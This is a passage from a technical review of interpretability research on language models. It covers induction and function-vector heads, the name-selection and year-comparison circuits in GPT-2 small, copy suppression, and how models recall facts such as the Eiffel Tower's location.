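When Muşat and colleagues allowed only these three to change, the model learned the task slightly faster than before. They also proved that the three always emerge in the same order, and that the total time grows with the square of the context length.

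This last result seems to conflict with Aoyama and colleagues' finding that, in ordinary language models, the heads formed after fewer updates when contexts were longer. The difference probably comes from the tasks. In the simple model, a longer prompt adds more wrong labels, and only the final prediction counts towards the loss. In ordinary training, the prediction at every position counts, and a longer text contains more repetitions to learn from.

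### Removing the circuit and transplanting it

*A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) tested induction heads on a harder kind of repetition. The sequences shuffle blocks such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a", where each letter stands for a random token. Because "c" comes before "a" in one block and before "b" in another, a head that attends equally to everything that has followed "c" will not predict the right token. Three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, still learned to predict these sequences from the prompt alone. When the researchers set the outputs of all the induction heads to zero, the two smaller models fell to chance, and the largest did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads did little harm.

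The models could do this because some induction heads in later layers attend selectively. One test prompt mentioned San Antonio with the Alamo and San Francisco with the Golden Gate Bridge, then mentioned the Alamo again and ended with "San". A head in layer 19 attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while one in layer 2 attended about equally to both. The selection seems to depend on heads that carry information about more than one preceding token. After Saanum and colleagues ablated one such head in layer 13, an induction head in the next layer still attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to select the right one.

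These sequences contain only repetition, so induction heads ought to matter most there. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result outside written text. In a model that handles both text and speech, ablating the prefix-matching heads reduced in-context learning far more than ablating random heads did. Half of the 50 highest-scoring heads for speech were also among the top 50 for text.

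Removing a single head gives less consistent results. Saldaña Ulloa ablated only the strongest induction head in each small model and measured copying on made-up sequences. The effect was clear in OPT-125M and two Pythia models but weak or statistically insignificant in the GPT-2 family, perhaps because other induction heads also did the copying. Ablating the MLP layer next to the head reduced copying at least as much. In Pythia-70M, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP layer and by 1.41 without the head. Saldaña Ulloa therefore claims only that induction circuits contribute to copying, not that they matter more than MLP layers.

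That MLP layer can't have helped the head find its target, because an MLP layer runs after the heads in its own layer, or alongside them in Pythia's design. It may still do something that later layers need. But a large effect from ablation doesn't show that the MLP layer does any copying, as an experiment by Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, makes clear. They examined the first MLP layer of a 127-million-parameter model:

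| First MLP layer | Previous-token head's score | Induction head's score | Loss on copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.99 | 0.70 | 6.2 |
| Set to zero | 0.03 | 0.03 | 11.5 |
| Replaced by its average output | 1.00 | 0.80 | 7.8 |

Setting the MLP layer's output to zero disabled both heads. Replacing the output with a constant, which contains no information about any particular token, left both heads working and preserved most of the copying. A previous-token head has to attend by position and ignore content, and it can do so using a signal that is the same everywhere. In this model, the MLP layer supplied that signal. A similar mechanism may explain the Pythia-70M result, though that result concerned a different model and the layer beside the induction head.

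Fittschen and colleagues also trained a model on 100 million words of English and copied the circuit (the first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads) into a model whose other weights were random. The new model had a different vocabulary, so it could not reuse anything tied to particular tokens. After 30 million words of further training, it had 79% of the advantage that the complete trained model had over one that started from random weights. Copying the first layer and six random heads from the same layers instead gave only 37%. They then built the circuit by hand, using a few measurements from the trained model but none of its weights, and got 102%. Few proposed circuits have been built from their descriptions and shown to work. The advantage shrank with longer training, as models that had started from random weights formed their own induction heads.

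### How much of in-context learning they explain

Olsson and colleagues had strong evidence for their larger proposal only in small models. When they ablated the induction heads in small models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning disappeared. For large models, they acknowledged that their evidence was only correlational. They used "in-context learning" to mean that a model's loss falls as a text goes on. Most researchers use the term more narrowly, for few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples. A model given "hot: cold, tall: short, wet:" should answer "dry".

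Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, showed that different heads drive the two. Their rival candidates were function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that the examples demonstrate. To find them, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task, such as giving opposites. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task, and insert the average:

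function-vector score = probability of the right answer with the average inserted - probability without it

If the score is high, the head's output can partly stand in for the missing examples.

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The two groups barely overlap, but heads that score highly as one kind tend to score fairly highly as the other, so simply ablating induction heads also removes some heads that carry function vectors. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads reduced it much more. On the older measure, the fall in loss between tokens 50 and 500, removing induction heads did more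 harm than removing function-vector heads in all but the smallest models, although the difference narrowed as models grew.

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same split in three models with about 3 billion parameters. They also found that the damage from losing induction heads kept growing with token position, whereas the damage from losing function-vector heads levelled off. This fits the idea that induction heads use repetition, since a longer text contains more to repeat.

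The two mechanisms may still have a common origin. In the Pythia models, induction heads appear around training step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training that later declined, and Yin and Steinhardt never saw a head change in the other direction. They speculate that induction is a stepping stone to the more abstract function-vector mechanism. Testing this would require preventing induction heads from forming and seeing whether function-vector heads still appear.

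Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested whether strengthening induction heads improves few-shot learning, as it should if induction is the bottleneck. They mixed short runs of random tokens, each followed by a copy of itself, into the training text of models with up to a billion parameters, keeping the amount of computation the same. Induction scores rose, but results on standard few-shot benchmarks hardly changed. At a billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on simple tasks such as capitalising a word. Ablating the strongest induction heads also did the most relative damage in models trained only on natural text. A high prefix-matching score therefore shows that a head can copy, but not how much the model relies on it.

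Function-vector heads don't all help either. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave three Pythia models prompts such as "3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,", where the answer is A because the last two numbers add up to more than 7. Wang calls the heads that supported the right answer writers and those that pushed against it cancellers. Setting the cancellers to zero raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task. In one combination, removing the writers lowered the log probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one by 0.25, and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing both changed almost nothing, so ablating only the whole group would have made these heads look irrelevant.

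However, the models did poorly on these tasks. The combination with the largest gain raised accuracy from 54.6% to 61.4%, where guessing would give about 50%. The roles also depend on the task. One group that opposed the right answer here supported it when the task was to give opposites. Wang's result is a good reason to treat the total effect of any group of heads, including the function-vector heads in the larger comparison, as a net figure.

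### Whether induction heads refute the statistics claim

People often cite induction heads as a counterexample to the claim that language models are "just statistics". Olsson and colleagues point out that the heads follow a simple algorithm and are "*not* memorizing a fixed table of n-gram statistics". Nelson Elhage, who helped discover them, told Quanta Magazine (2022) that what an induction head does looks more like abstract reasoning, "or implementing an algorithm".

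The obvious reply is that the algorithm itself computes statistics, only from the prompt instead of the training text. Suppose "dax" has occurred three times, followed twice by "mip" and once by "lorp". An induction head that attends equally to all three followers outputs

2/3 × value of "mip" + 1/3 × value of "lorp"

The weights are exactly the bigram probabilities found by counting pairs in the prompt. Later layers and the softmax still have to turn this output into a prediction. The same principle extends to longer sequences, and *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough to match contexts of any fixed length.

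Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, found trained models doing something close to this. They generated artificial languages from random automata, simple machines that move between a few states and emit a symbol at each move. Each prompt contained 10 to 20 strings from a language that was not in the training data, and the model had to predict the next symbol. In an eight-layer transformer, heads in layers 2 and 3 attended to the previous token. A head in layer 5 was an induction head that matched two tokens instead of one, attending to whatever had followed earlier occurrences of the last two tokens.

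They then compared the predictions of a 12-layer transformer with those of simpler methods, using the same distance as Nguyen's n-gram study, the share of probability that would have to move:

| Compared with the 12-layer transformer | Distance |
|---|---|
| Small network that sees only n-gram frequencies from the prompt | 0.16 |
| 3-gram model of the prompt | 0.21 |
| Algorithm that tries to reconstruct the automaton | 0.31 |
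| True probabilities of the language | 0.36 |

The transformer's predictions were closer to n-gram counts than to those of a method that tries to infer the underlying machine. A two-layer transformer was closer to a 2-gram model (a distance of 0.20) than to a 3-gram model (0.25), as one would expect if more layers allow longer matches. These models were trained only on artificial languages, and a distance of 0.16 leaves some of their behaviour unexplained. Counts from the prompt are evidently useful for ordinary text too, since Akyürek and colleagues built n-gram heads into language models with 340 million parameters and their perplexity on such text (a measure of how poorly a model predicts) fell by up to 6.7%.

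The reply is therefore correct about what induction heads compute, but accepting it means dropping the look-up reading of the statistics claim, because a model that continues random tokens has no stored sequence to retrieve. The shallow-rules reading is better supported. "Expect whatever followed this token last time" is a shallow rule, and the error on "Mrs Potter" is the kind of mistake that such a rule produces.

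Few-shot learning is harder to explain by counting which token followed which in the prompt. In Yin and Steinhardt's tests, the right answer never appeared in the prompt, so these counts could not have supplied it. The examples can show that the task is to give opposites, but the answer "dry" has to come from the model's weights.

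## Two circuits in GPT-2 small: picking the right name and a later year

An induction head repeats whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared. But many predictions require choosing between two words in the prompt, or producing a token that isn't in the prompt. Two early studies traced how GPT-2 small, a weak model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, handles one task of each kind. The studies matter today mainly as worked examples, and researchers have since looked for similar circuits in larger models.

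GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Researchers number layers and heads from 0, so head 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer.

### Picking the name that occurs once

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called this task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. On 100,000 of these, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference between the two names was 3.56. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable. Both measures compare only the two names and ignore all other tokens. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*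 (2026) applied a stricter test, and GPT-2 small was about 80% accurate on it.

A person could solve the task by finding the name that occurs twice, ruling it out and giving the other one. The circuit does much the same, in steps at different positions in the sentence.

The circuit starts at the second "John", where duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name is a repeat, including where it first occurred. Induction heads produce the same signal in two steps. Previous-token heads first record at "went" that the token before it was "John", and the induction heads at the second "John" then attend to "went". An induction head would normally raise the logit of "went", but here later heads use its output as a pointer to the first "John".

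This information then has to reach the last token, "to", where the model predicts the next token. There, S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject") attend to the second "John" and copy the information. Their output changes the queries of the name-mover heads in later layers, so those heads attend less to "John". On average, the name movers put 59% of their attention on "Mary", and they copy her name, which raises its logit.

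| Heads | Number | Read from | Write to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | first "John" | "went" | record that "John" came before |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | first "John" | second "John" | mark the name as a repeat |
| Induction | 4 | "went" | second "John" | mark the name as a repeat |
| S-inhibition | 4 | second "John" | "to" | steer name movers away from "John" |
| Name-mover | 3 | "Mary" | "to" | raise the logit of "Mary" |
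| Negative name-mover | 2 | "Mary" | "to" | lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name-mover | 8 | mostly the names | "to" | replace name movers after ablation |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output with a method they called path patching. It restricts activation patching to a chosen route, such as from one head to the logits without passing through any other head. The replacement values came from sentences with three unrelated names, none repeated. The researchers first patched each head's direct route to the logits, which identified heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 as the name movers. They then patched the routes into the name movers' queries, which identified the S-inhibition heads, and repeated the process to find earlier heads.

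The S-inhibition heads could work by marking a name to avoid ("John") or a place to avoid (wherever "John" first stood). To separate the two, Wang and colleagues took these heads' output from altered sentences and inserted it into the original run. For example, swapping the first two names changes where "John" first stands but not who is giving the drink. The table shows the resulting logit difference between the right and the wrong name:

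| Signal about the name | Place signal intact | Place signal reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.55 | -0.99 |
| From an unrelated name | 2.45 | -1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | -3.16 |

A simple formula fits all six values with an average error of 7% of the normal score:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × place + 0.99 × name

Each variable is 1 when its signal is intact and -1 when it is reversed, and "name" is 0 when the signal comes from an unrelated name. The place signal therefore has more than twice the effect of the name signal. It seems to record the distance between the two mentions of "John", because adding text before the sentence barely changed the result.

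The complete circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads. Each head is counted only at the position where it acts, so the circuit includes 1.1% of all head-position pairs. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, the logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10. They report this as 87% of the full model's performance, which is the ratio of the two logit differences, without subtracting what a fully ablated model would score. They left all the MLP layers intact.

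### Backup heads and heads that oppose the answer

Ablating all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, which surprised Wang and colleagues because these heads write the answer. Other heads that had contributed little before now wrote the right name, and the eight strongest of these are the backup name movers in the table. Four behave much like ordinary name movers, two copy both names equally, and the other two attend mainly to "John".

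The two negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, attend to "Mary", the correct name, but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues guessed that they make the model less confident because training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, examined what head 10.7 does on ordinary web text. In "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict a second "love". This prediction causes head 10.7 to attend to the first "love" and lower the word's logit, which makes "war" more likely. They call this copy suppression. It improves the model's predictions on most text, but in the name task the right answer is a repeated name, and the head lowers its logit too.

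The head's weights fit this description. If the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most for 85% of the vocabulary. For 96% of the vocabulary, the token that the head attends to most is the one the model is currently predicting. (Both figures come from a simplified setting in which each position contains information about only one token.) McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They let it attend only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and let it do nothing but lower the logits of those tokens. They compared how far this shifted the model's probabilities with the shift from ablating the head's direct effect altogether:

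share explained = 1 - (shift with only copy suppression left / shift with the head ablated)

The result was 76.9%. Few accounts of any component cover such varied text, but this one doesn't predict exactly when the head will act or how strongly.

Copy suppression also explains part of the recovery after ablation. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads lower its logit less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the recovery to this. The backup heads, by contrast, normally attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it, so once the name movers are gone, they attend to it more and copy it themselves. Researchers only partly understand why they respond this way.

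It is also unclear why the model has backup components. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it cannot rely on any one of them. However, McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models trained without dropout, so at least the part of the recovery that comes from copy suppression does not depend on dropout.

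More training on the task strengthens the circuit. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small on these sentences, and the logit difference rose to 11.56 after three passes through the data. The original heads did the same jobs more strongly, and some backup heads became regular name movers. The direct contribution of one of these, head 10.10, rose from 0.4 to 1.8. The negative heads also grew stronger, even though they lower the model's score on the task.

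### What the first account left out

All 26 components of the circuit are attention heads, and Wang and colleagues did little work on the MLP layers. Ablating the first MLP layer gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. Ablating any one of the later layers did little harm, but ablating all of them together lowered the logit difference to -1.1, so "John" again had the higher logit. The later layers are therefore necessary as a group, but Wang and colleagues don't explain what these layers do.

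The first MLP layer probably turns each token's embedding into a form that later heads can use. McDougall and colleagues treat its output as the model's "effective embedding" for this reason. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) divides the credit for a prediction among the model's parts and reports a similar route on one prompt, where the strongest path into an S-inhibition head's values ran from the repeated name's embedding through the first MLP layer. The method also recovered the main connections in the original account: previous-token heads to induction heads, duplicate-token and induction heads to S-inhibition heads, and S-inhibition heads to name movers.

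The circuit also failed the hardest test that Wang and colleagues gave it. If a circuit contains everything the model uses for a task, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should leave similar scores. This held when they removed random heads from the circuit or a whole class, such as all the name movers. But a search for the worst cases found mixed groups of heads whose removal left the two scores up to 3.09 apart, almost as much as the full model's logit difference. The model must have other ways to do the task, which the faithfulness scores did not reveal. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without any backup or negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit did. Later studies have found many different circuits for the same task. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) found in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific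 Circuits in Language Models* that even within GPT-2 small, the circuit depends on which of the two names comes first.

The account did predict one of the model's weaknesses. If the circuit works by detecting repeated names, it should fail when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the one in which John gives something away. The model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the standard sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. They admit that someone could have thought of such examples without knowing the circuit, but the circuit's rule, "give the name that occurs once", explains why the examples work. The rule is shallow because it usually gets the right answer without using any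 information about who gave what to whom.

### Predicting a later year

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, chose a task whose answer isn't in the prompt. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", a sensible model should predict a number above 32. GPT-2 small reads most such years as two tokens, here "17" and "32", so its next token completes the end year. They scored it with

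probability difference = total probability of "33" to "99" - total probability of "00" to "32"

Across 10,000 sentences with different events and years, the average was 81.7%, and the most likely year was valid every time. The probabilities are high just after the start year and fall 15 to 20 years later. Hanna and colleagues think this reflects how long wars, dynasties and pilgrimages tend to last in the training text. If they are right, the model's answer combines a rule about order with learned statistics about durations.

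They also used path patching, taking the replacement values from the same sentence with the last two digits of the start year changed to "01". A component that normally favours years after 32 will then favour years after 01, including wrong ones such as 15. The last four MLP layers (8 to 11) and head 9.1 had the strongest direct effects on the logits. An MLP layer cannot read from other positions, so seven attention heads first carry information about "32" to the end of the sentence by attending from the last "17" to "32".

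Two of these, heads 5.5 and 6.9, are also induction heads in the name circuit. They would attend to "32" because the last token is "17" and "32" followed "17" earlier. The heads' direct contribution to the logits favours "32" over every other token. That would be a wrong answer, since the task requires a later year, but it gives the MLP layers the number they need. *Beyond Components* (2025) found that head 9.1 picks out the two digits using several directions in its weights rather than one.

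The MLP layers then turn "32" into a preference for later years. Layers 9 and 10 raise the logits of the years after the start year, and layer 11 mainly raises those of the next 50 years or so. Layer 8 shows no such pattern. To see how it contributes, Hanna and colleagues patched its direct route to the logits separately from its routes through later MLP layers, and did the same for layers 9 and 10:

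| MLP layer | Fall in performance, direct route | Fall in performance, through later MLP layers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |

Layer 8 therefore works mostly by preparing the input for the layers after it, while layer 10 acts mostly on the output.

### How neurons add up to a comparison

Hanna and colleagues then patched each of the 3,072 neurons in MLP layer 10. Most had almost no effect. Even the most important ones could not compare two years, because of how a neuron works:

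neuron's contribution to an end year's logit = activation for this start year × fixed weight for that end year

Changing the start year strengthens, weakens or flips the sign of a single neuron's pattern of contributions, but it cannot move the boundary between favoured and unfavoured years from 32 to 60. Several neurons together can. In an invented example, suppose the only possible end years are 20, 50 and 80. One neuron always adds 1 to the logit of 80. A second adds 1 to the logit of 50 if the start year is below 50, and a third adds 1 to the logit of 20 if the start year is below 20. With a start year of 10, all three end years gain. With 40, only 50 and 80 do, and with 70, only 80 does. The sum favours end years later than the start year, although no single neuron compares the two.

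The real neurons are less regular. One of the ten most important always favours late years, and another lowers the logits of all years when the start year is close to the end of the century. The sum of all ten roughly favours the years after the start year, and summing the top 100 or 200 makes the boundary sharper.

How the MLP layers represent the start year is less clear. When Hanna and colleagues plotted the vectors entering these layers in two dimensions, the start years lay in order along a curve. This ordering may play some part in how the model compares years, but tests don't show that the model depends on it. Removing the two dimensions hardly changed the model's performance, and even removing everything about the start year that a linear method could find in the heads' output lowered the probability difference only from 81.7% to 64.7%.

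Hanna and colleagues tested the whole circuit by giving the real start year only to the connections inside it and "01" to everything else, including the earlier MLP layers. The probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's. When they swapped the two inputs, the difference fell to -36.6%, so the model mostly chose invalid years. The first test started with the seven heads and took their inputs as given. A larger version that goes back to the input tokens adds the first four MLP layers and three heads in layer 0, and it reached 71.5%.

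### Where the year circuit transfers and where it misfires

Hanna and colleagues also tried the circuit on other prompts, which the table shows with "32" in place of the number that varies. The last column gives the share of the model's performance that the original circuit recovers on its own.

| Prompt | Should be | GPT-2 small predicts | Circuit recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17 | above 32 | above 32 | 98.8% |
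| The price of that gem ranges from $ 1732 to $ 17 | above 32 | above 32 | 88.9% |
| 1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17 | above 32 | above 32 | 67.8% |
| The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17 | below 32 | above 32 | over 90% |
| The war lasted from the year 732 BC to the year 7 | below 32 | above 32 | over 90% |
| 1732 is smaller than 17 | above 32 | 32 | not in use |

In the first two cases, the circuit also works with new wording and with prices instead of years. The plain list of numbers needs one more MLP layer and two more heads, which bring recovery to 90.3%. The correct answer to the next two prompts is a smaller number, but GPT-2 small gives a larger one, using the same circuit. On "1732 is smaller than 17", a larger number is correct and the circuit would have helped, but the model relies on other components and repeats "32".

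The circuit is also active on unsorted lists of random numbers. After a short list, GPT-2 small mostly predicts a number larger than the last one, and this tendency disappears only when the list reaches about 20 numbers. The circuit seems to follow a rule such as "when a second number begins like the first, make it bigger", and words like "ended" or "BC" seem to have little effect on it.

Hanna and colleagues place this between memorisation and a general ability to compare numbers. There are fewer than 100 possible start years, so the MLP layers might store which years come after each one. The experiments can't rule this out. But even if the last step is a look-up, the model still has to find the right number in the prompt and carry it to the right position, and it can do so in sentences about prices as well as wars. The statistics claim can be read as being about shallow rules or about look-up,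 and the mistakes on "ended" and "BC" are better evidence for the first reading.

### Which parts appear in larger models

The parts of the name circuit also appear in other models, but their importance varies. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for both circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each model, they searched for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of its performance. Larger models had larger circuits. They then used path patching to check what the heads did, and found name movers, induction heads and copy-suppression heads. In Pythia, the copy-suppression heads help, mostly by lowering the logit of the wrong name, which occurs twice. During training, a function sometimes moved from one head to another, but the overall method stayed the same.

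Chen and colleagues found signs of the duplicate-name step in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. At every size, the second mention of the repeated name contributed less to that name's logit than the first did, as expected if the second mention triggers the suppression. This is weaker evidence than an intervention, because their method only divides up the credit for a prediction without changing anything in the model.

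*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) found that the most important heads differed across three models with about a billion active parameters. Xu chose heads by their attention patterns and ablated each group in turn. In Pythia 1B, removing the previous-token heads lowered accuracy on the name task by 82 percentage points. The S-inhibition heads mattered most in OLMo 1B (32 points), and the name movers mattered most in the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE (18 points). In Pythia, removing the heads classed as name movers raised accuracy by 7 points. This may be because Xu selected heads by attention alone, and a head that suppresses "Mary" attends to that name just as a head that copies it does. When Xu removed the name movers and S-inhibition heads together, Pythia gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one.

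Xu also reports that GPT-2 small can't do the task, preferring the right name on only 57% of prompts. That conflicts with the 99.3% in the original study and with the 80% accuracy in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, so Xu's figure is a poor reason to doubt the original circuit.

The evidence for copy suppression is similar. McDougall and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 Medium whose weights show the same pattern, and both are among the three heads that work most strongly against the right answer in the name task. They did not explain in detail how these heads work.

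There is less evidence on the year circuit. *Beyond Patching* (2026) found that Pythia-160M uses five heads and parts of its last two MLP layers, and that these MLP parts also help it make verbs agree with their subjects. In GPT-2 small, the same method found only two heads. Interventions by Hanna and colleagues had shown that the late MLP layers are essential there, so some of the difference between the models may come from the method. In Xu's experiments, removing five heads chosen for the task lowered accuracy by 69 points in Pythia 1B, but by only 1 point in OLMo and 5 in OLMoE. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studied how a deeper model identifies the greater of two numbers. There, too, a head copies one of the numbers to a later position, and the model represents the size of each number along a single direction. None of these studies tested a model close in size to today's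 leading chatbots.

### Selecting and computing

The two circuits use attention heads and MLP layers differently because only one of the answers is already in the prompt. To produce "Mary", the model has to select one of the earlier tokens and copy it, which attention heads can do. No head can copy "45" from a sentence whose only numbers are "1732" and "17". The heads in the year circuit supply "32", and the MLP layers have to compute which years come after it.

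The two published accounts also differ partly because they used different methods. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers running when they tested their circuit, while Hanna and colleagues patched them one by one. Attention heads do most of the selecting in the name task, but they can't complete it alone, because GPT-2 small picks the wrong name when all its later MLP layers are removed.

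## Recalling a fact: how a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in"

To complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", a model has to use an association stored in its weights. It can't copy "Paris" from the prompt, as GPT-2 small can with "Mary", and no rule leads from the words "Eiffel" and "Tower" to "Paris" in the way that one leads from "32" to a later year. Researchers divide such prompts into a subject ("The Eiffel Tower") and a relation ("is in"), and call the missing answer the attribute. A model may have stored many attributes of a famous subject, so it has to select the right one as well as retrieve it.

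The standard account of how models do this comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. It has three steps:

1. At "Tower", the last token of the subject, early MLP layers add many attributes to the residual stream, such as "Paris", "France" and "iron". This is subject enrichment.
2. Attention heads carry information about the relation to the last position in the prompt, "in".
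3. In later layers, heads at the last position attend to "Tower" and extract the attribute that fits the relation, which raises the logit of "Paris".

Enrichment relies on associations stored in the weights of MLP layers. Carrying the relation only moves information, and extraction mostly does the same, though some of the heads involved also store associations. When the subject comes first, its enrichment can't depend on the relation, because no position can attend to later ones. The MLP layers therefore have to add attributes that may not be needed to complete the prompt.

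### Causal tracing

The first evidence for the role of MLP layers came from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They tested GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 facts. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that damages the prompt instead of swapping in another one. The model first runs normally. In a second run, the researchers add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which makes the right answer less probable. A third run keeps the noise but restores one vector from the first run:

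indirect effect = probability of the answer with one vector restored - probability with noise alone

The noise lowered the answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector, the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15, brought back 8.7 points. When Meng and colleagues instead restored the outputs of MLP layers at that token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more.

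To test whether the MLP layers contribute to recall, Meng and colleagues restored a vector in an early layer but froze the MLP outputs at that token at their noisy values. The restored vector then lost its effect. Vectors restored in higher layers kept most of theirs, and freezing the attention outputs instead did not cause a similar loss. Evidently, the early vectors identify the subject, but the middle MLP layers are needed to turn that into an answer. The researchers hypothesised that these layers store the facts.

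### Blocking attention and reading the subject's vector

Causal tracing shows which vectors carry useful information, but not when that information reaches the last position. Geva and colleagues used attention knockout to find out when it does. They set the attention scores between two positions to minus infinity in several neighbouring layers at once, so that softmax gives them a weight of zero. They tested GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that it answered correctly.

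Stopping the last position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35–45%, with the largest drops in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject does. This method can miss information that moves between the positions in layers where attention isn't blocked.

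To see what the subject's vector contains, they multiplied it by the model's output vectors, as if the model had to predict a token from it straight away. They took the top 50 tokens and measured what share appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose through the layers to almost 50%. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Setting ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero at the subject's position cut the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention layers cut it by less than 30%.

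These tokens are associated with the subject, but not all of them reflect facts about it. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, they included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Geva and colleagues also acknowledge that reading a middle layer with the final layer's vocabulary is only an approximation.

The answer was the top token in the output of at least one attention layer at the last position for 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. In these cases the answer ranked only about 1,000th, on average, in the subject's own vector, so the heads do more than pass on whatever is strongest there. The heads also depend on enrichment, since extraction became up to 50% less frequent when the researchers gave them the subject's vector from an early layer.

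In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL, a head's own weights linked one of the subject's tokens to the answer. These links were spread over 150 heads. This suggests that heads store some facts themselves, rather than only moving facts stored in MLP layers.

### Adding up partial answers

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found in *Summing Up the Facts* that the attention heads at the last position in Pythia-2.8B extract more than the attribute the prompt calls for. They split each head's direct contribution to the logits according to the token it came from, for 106 prompts covering ten relations.

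Some heads, called subject heads, read mainly from the subject and raise the scores of its attributes whatever the relation is. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one still raises the score of "basketball". Relation heads read mainly from the relation and raise the scores of many possible answers, such as a whole range of countries, without favouring the right one. Mixed heads do both. The MLP layers at the last position behave much like relation heads.

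None of these needs to find the answer alone, because the residual stream adds their outputs. Here is an invented example for "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of":

| Contribution to the logit of | "France" | "Paris" | "Belgium" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads reading the subject | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Heads reading the relation, and MLP layers | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 2 |

"France" ties with a wrong answer in each row, but when the rows are added together it is about 7.4 times as probable as either wrong answer. The real model's top three predictions for this prompt are, in order, "France", "Belgium" and "Paris". For the Colosseum they are "Italy", "Albania" and "Rome". A model that extracted only the matching attribute would have little reason to rank "Paris", a city, third.

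Chughtai and colleagues also point out that the study of the name circuit in GPT-2 small left out why the model predicts a name at all, which would be like ignoring the relation heads in factual recall. Their own analysis covers only direct contributions to the logits, does not measure how much each mechanism matters, and relies on a somewhat arbitrary boundary between types of head. However, they found the same three types in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and a larger Pythia model.

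### Editing a fact, and what that says about where it is

Meng and colleagues tried to confirm their storage hypothesis by rewriting facts. Their method, ROME, treats the second weight matrix W of one MLP layer as a table that turns a vector of neuron activations k into an output Wk. For "The Eiffel Tower", they would take the average activations k* at "Tower" and search for an output v* that makes the model predict a new city, say "Rome". They then change the matrix:

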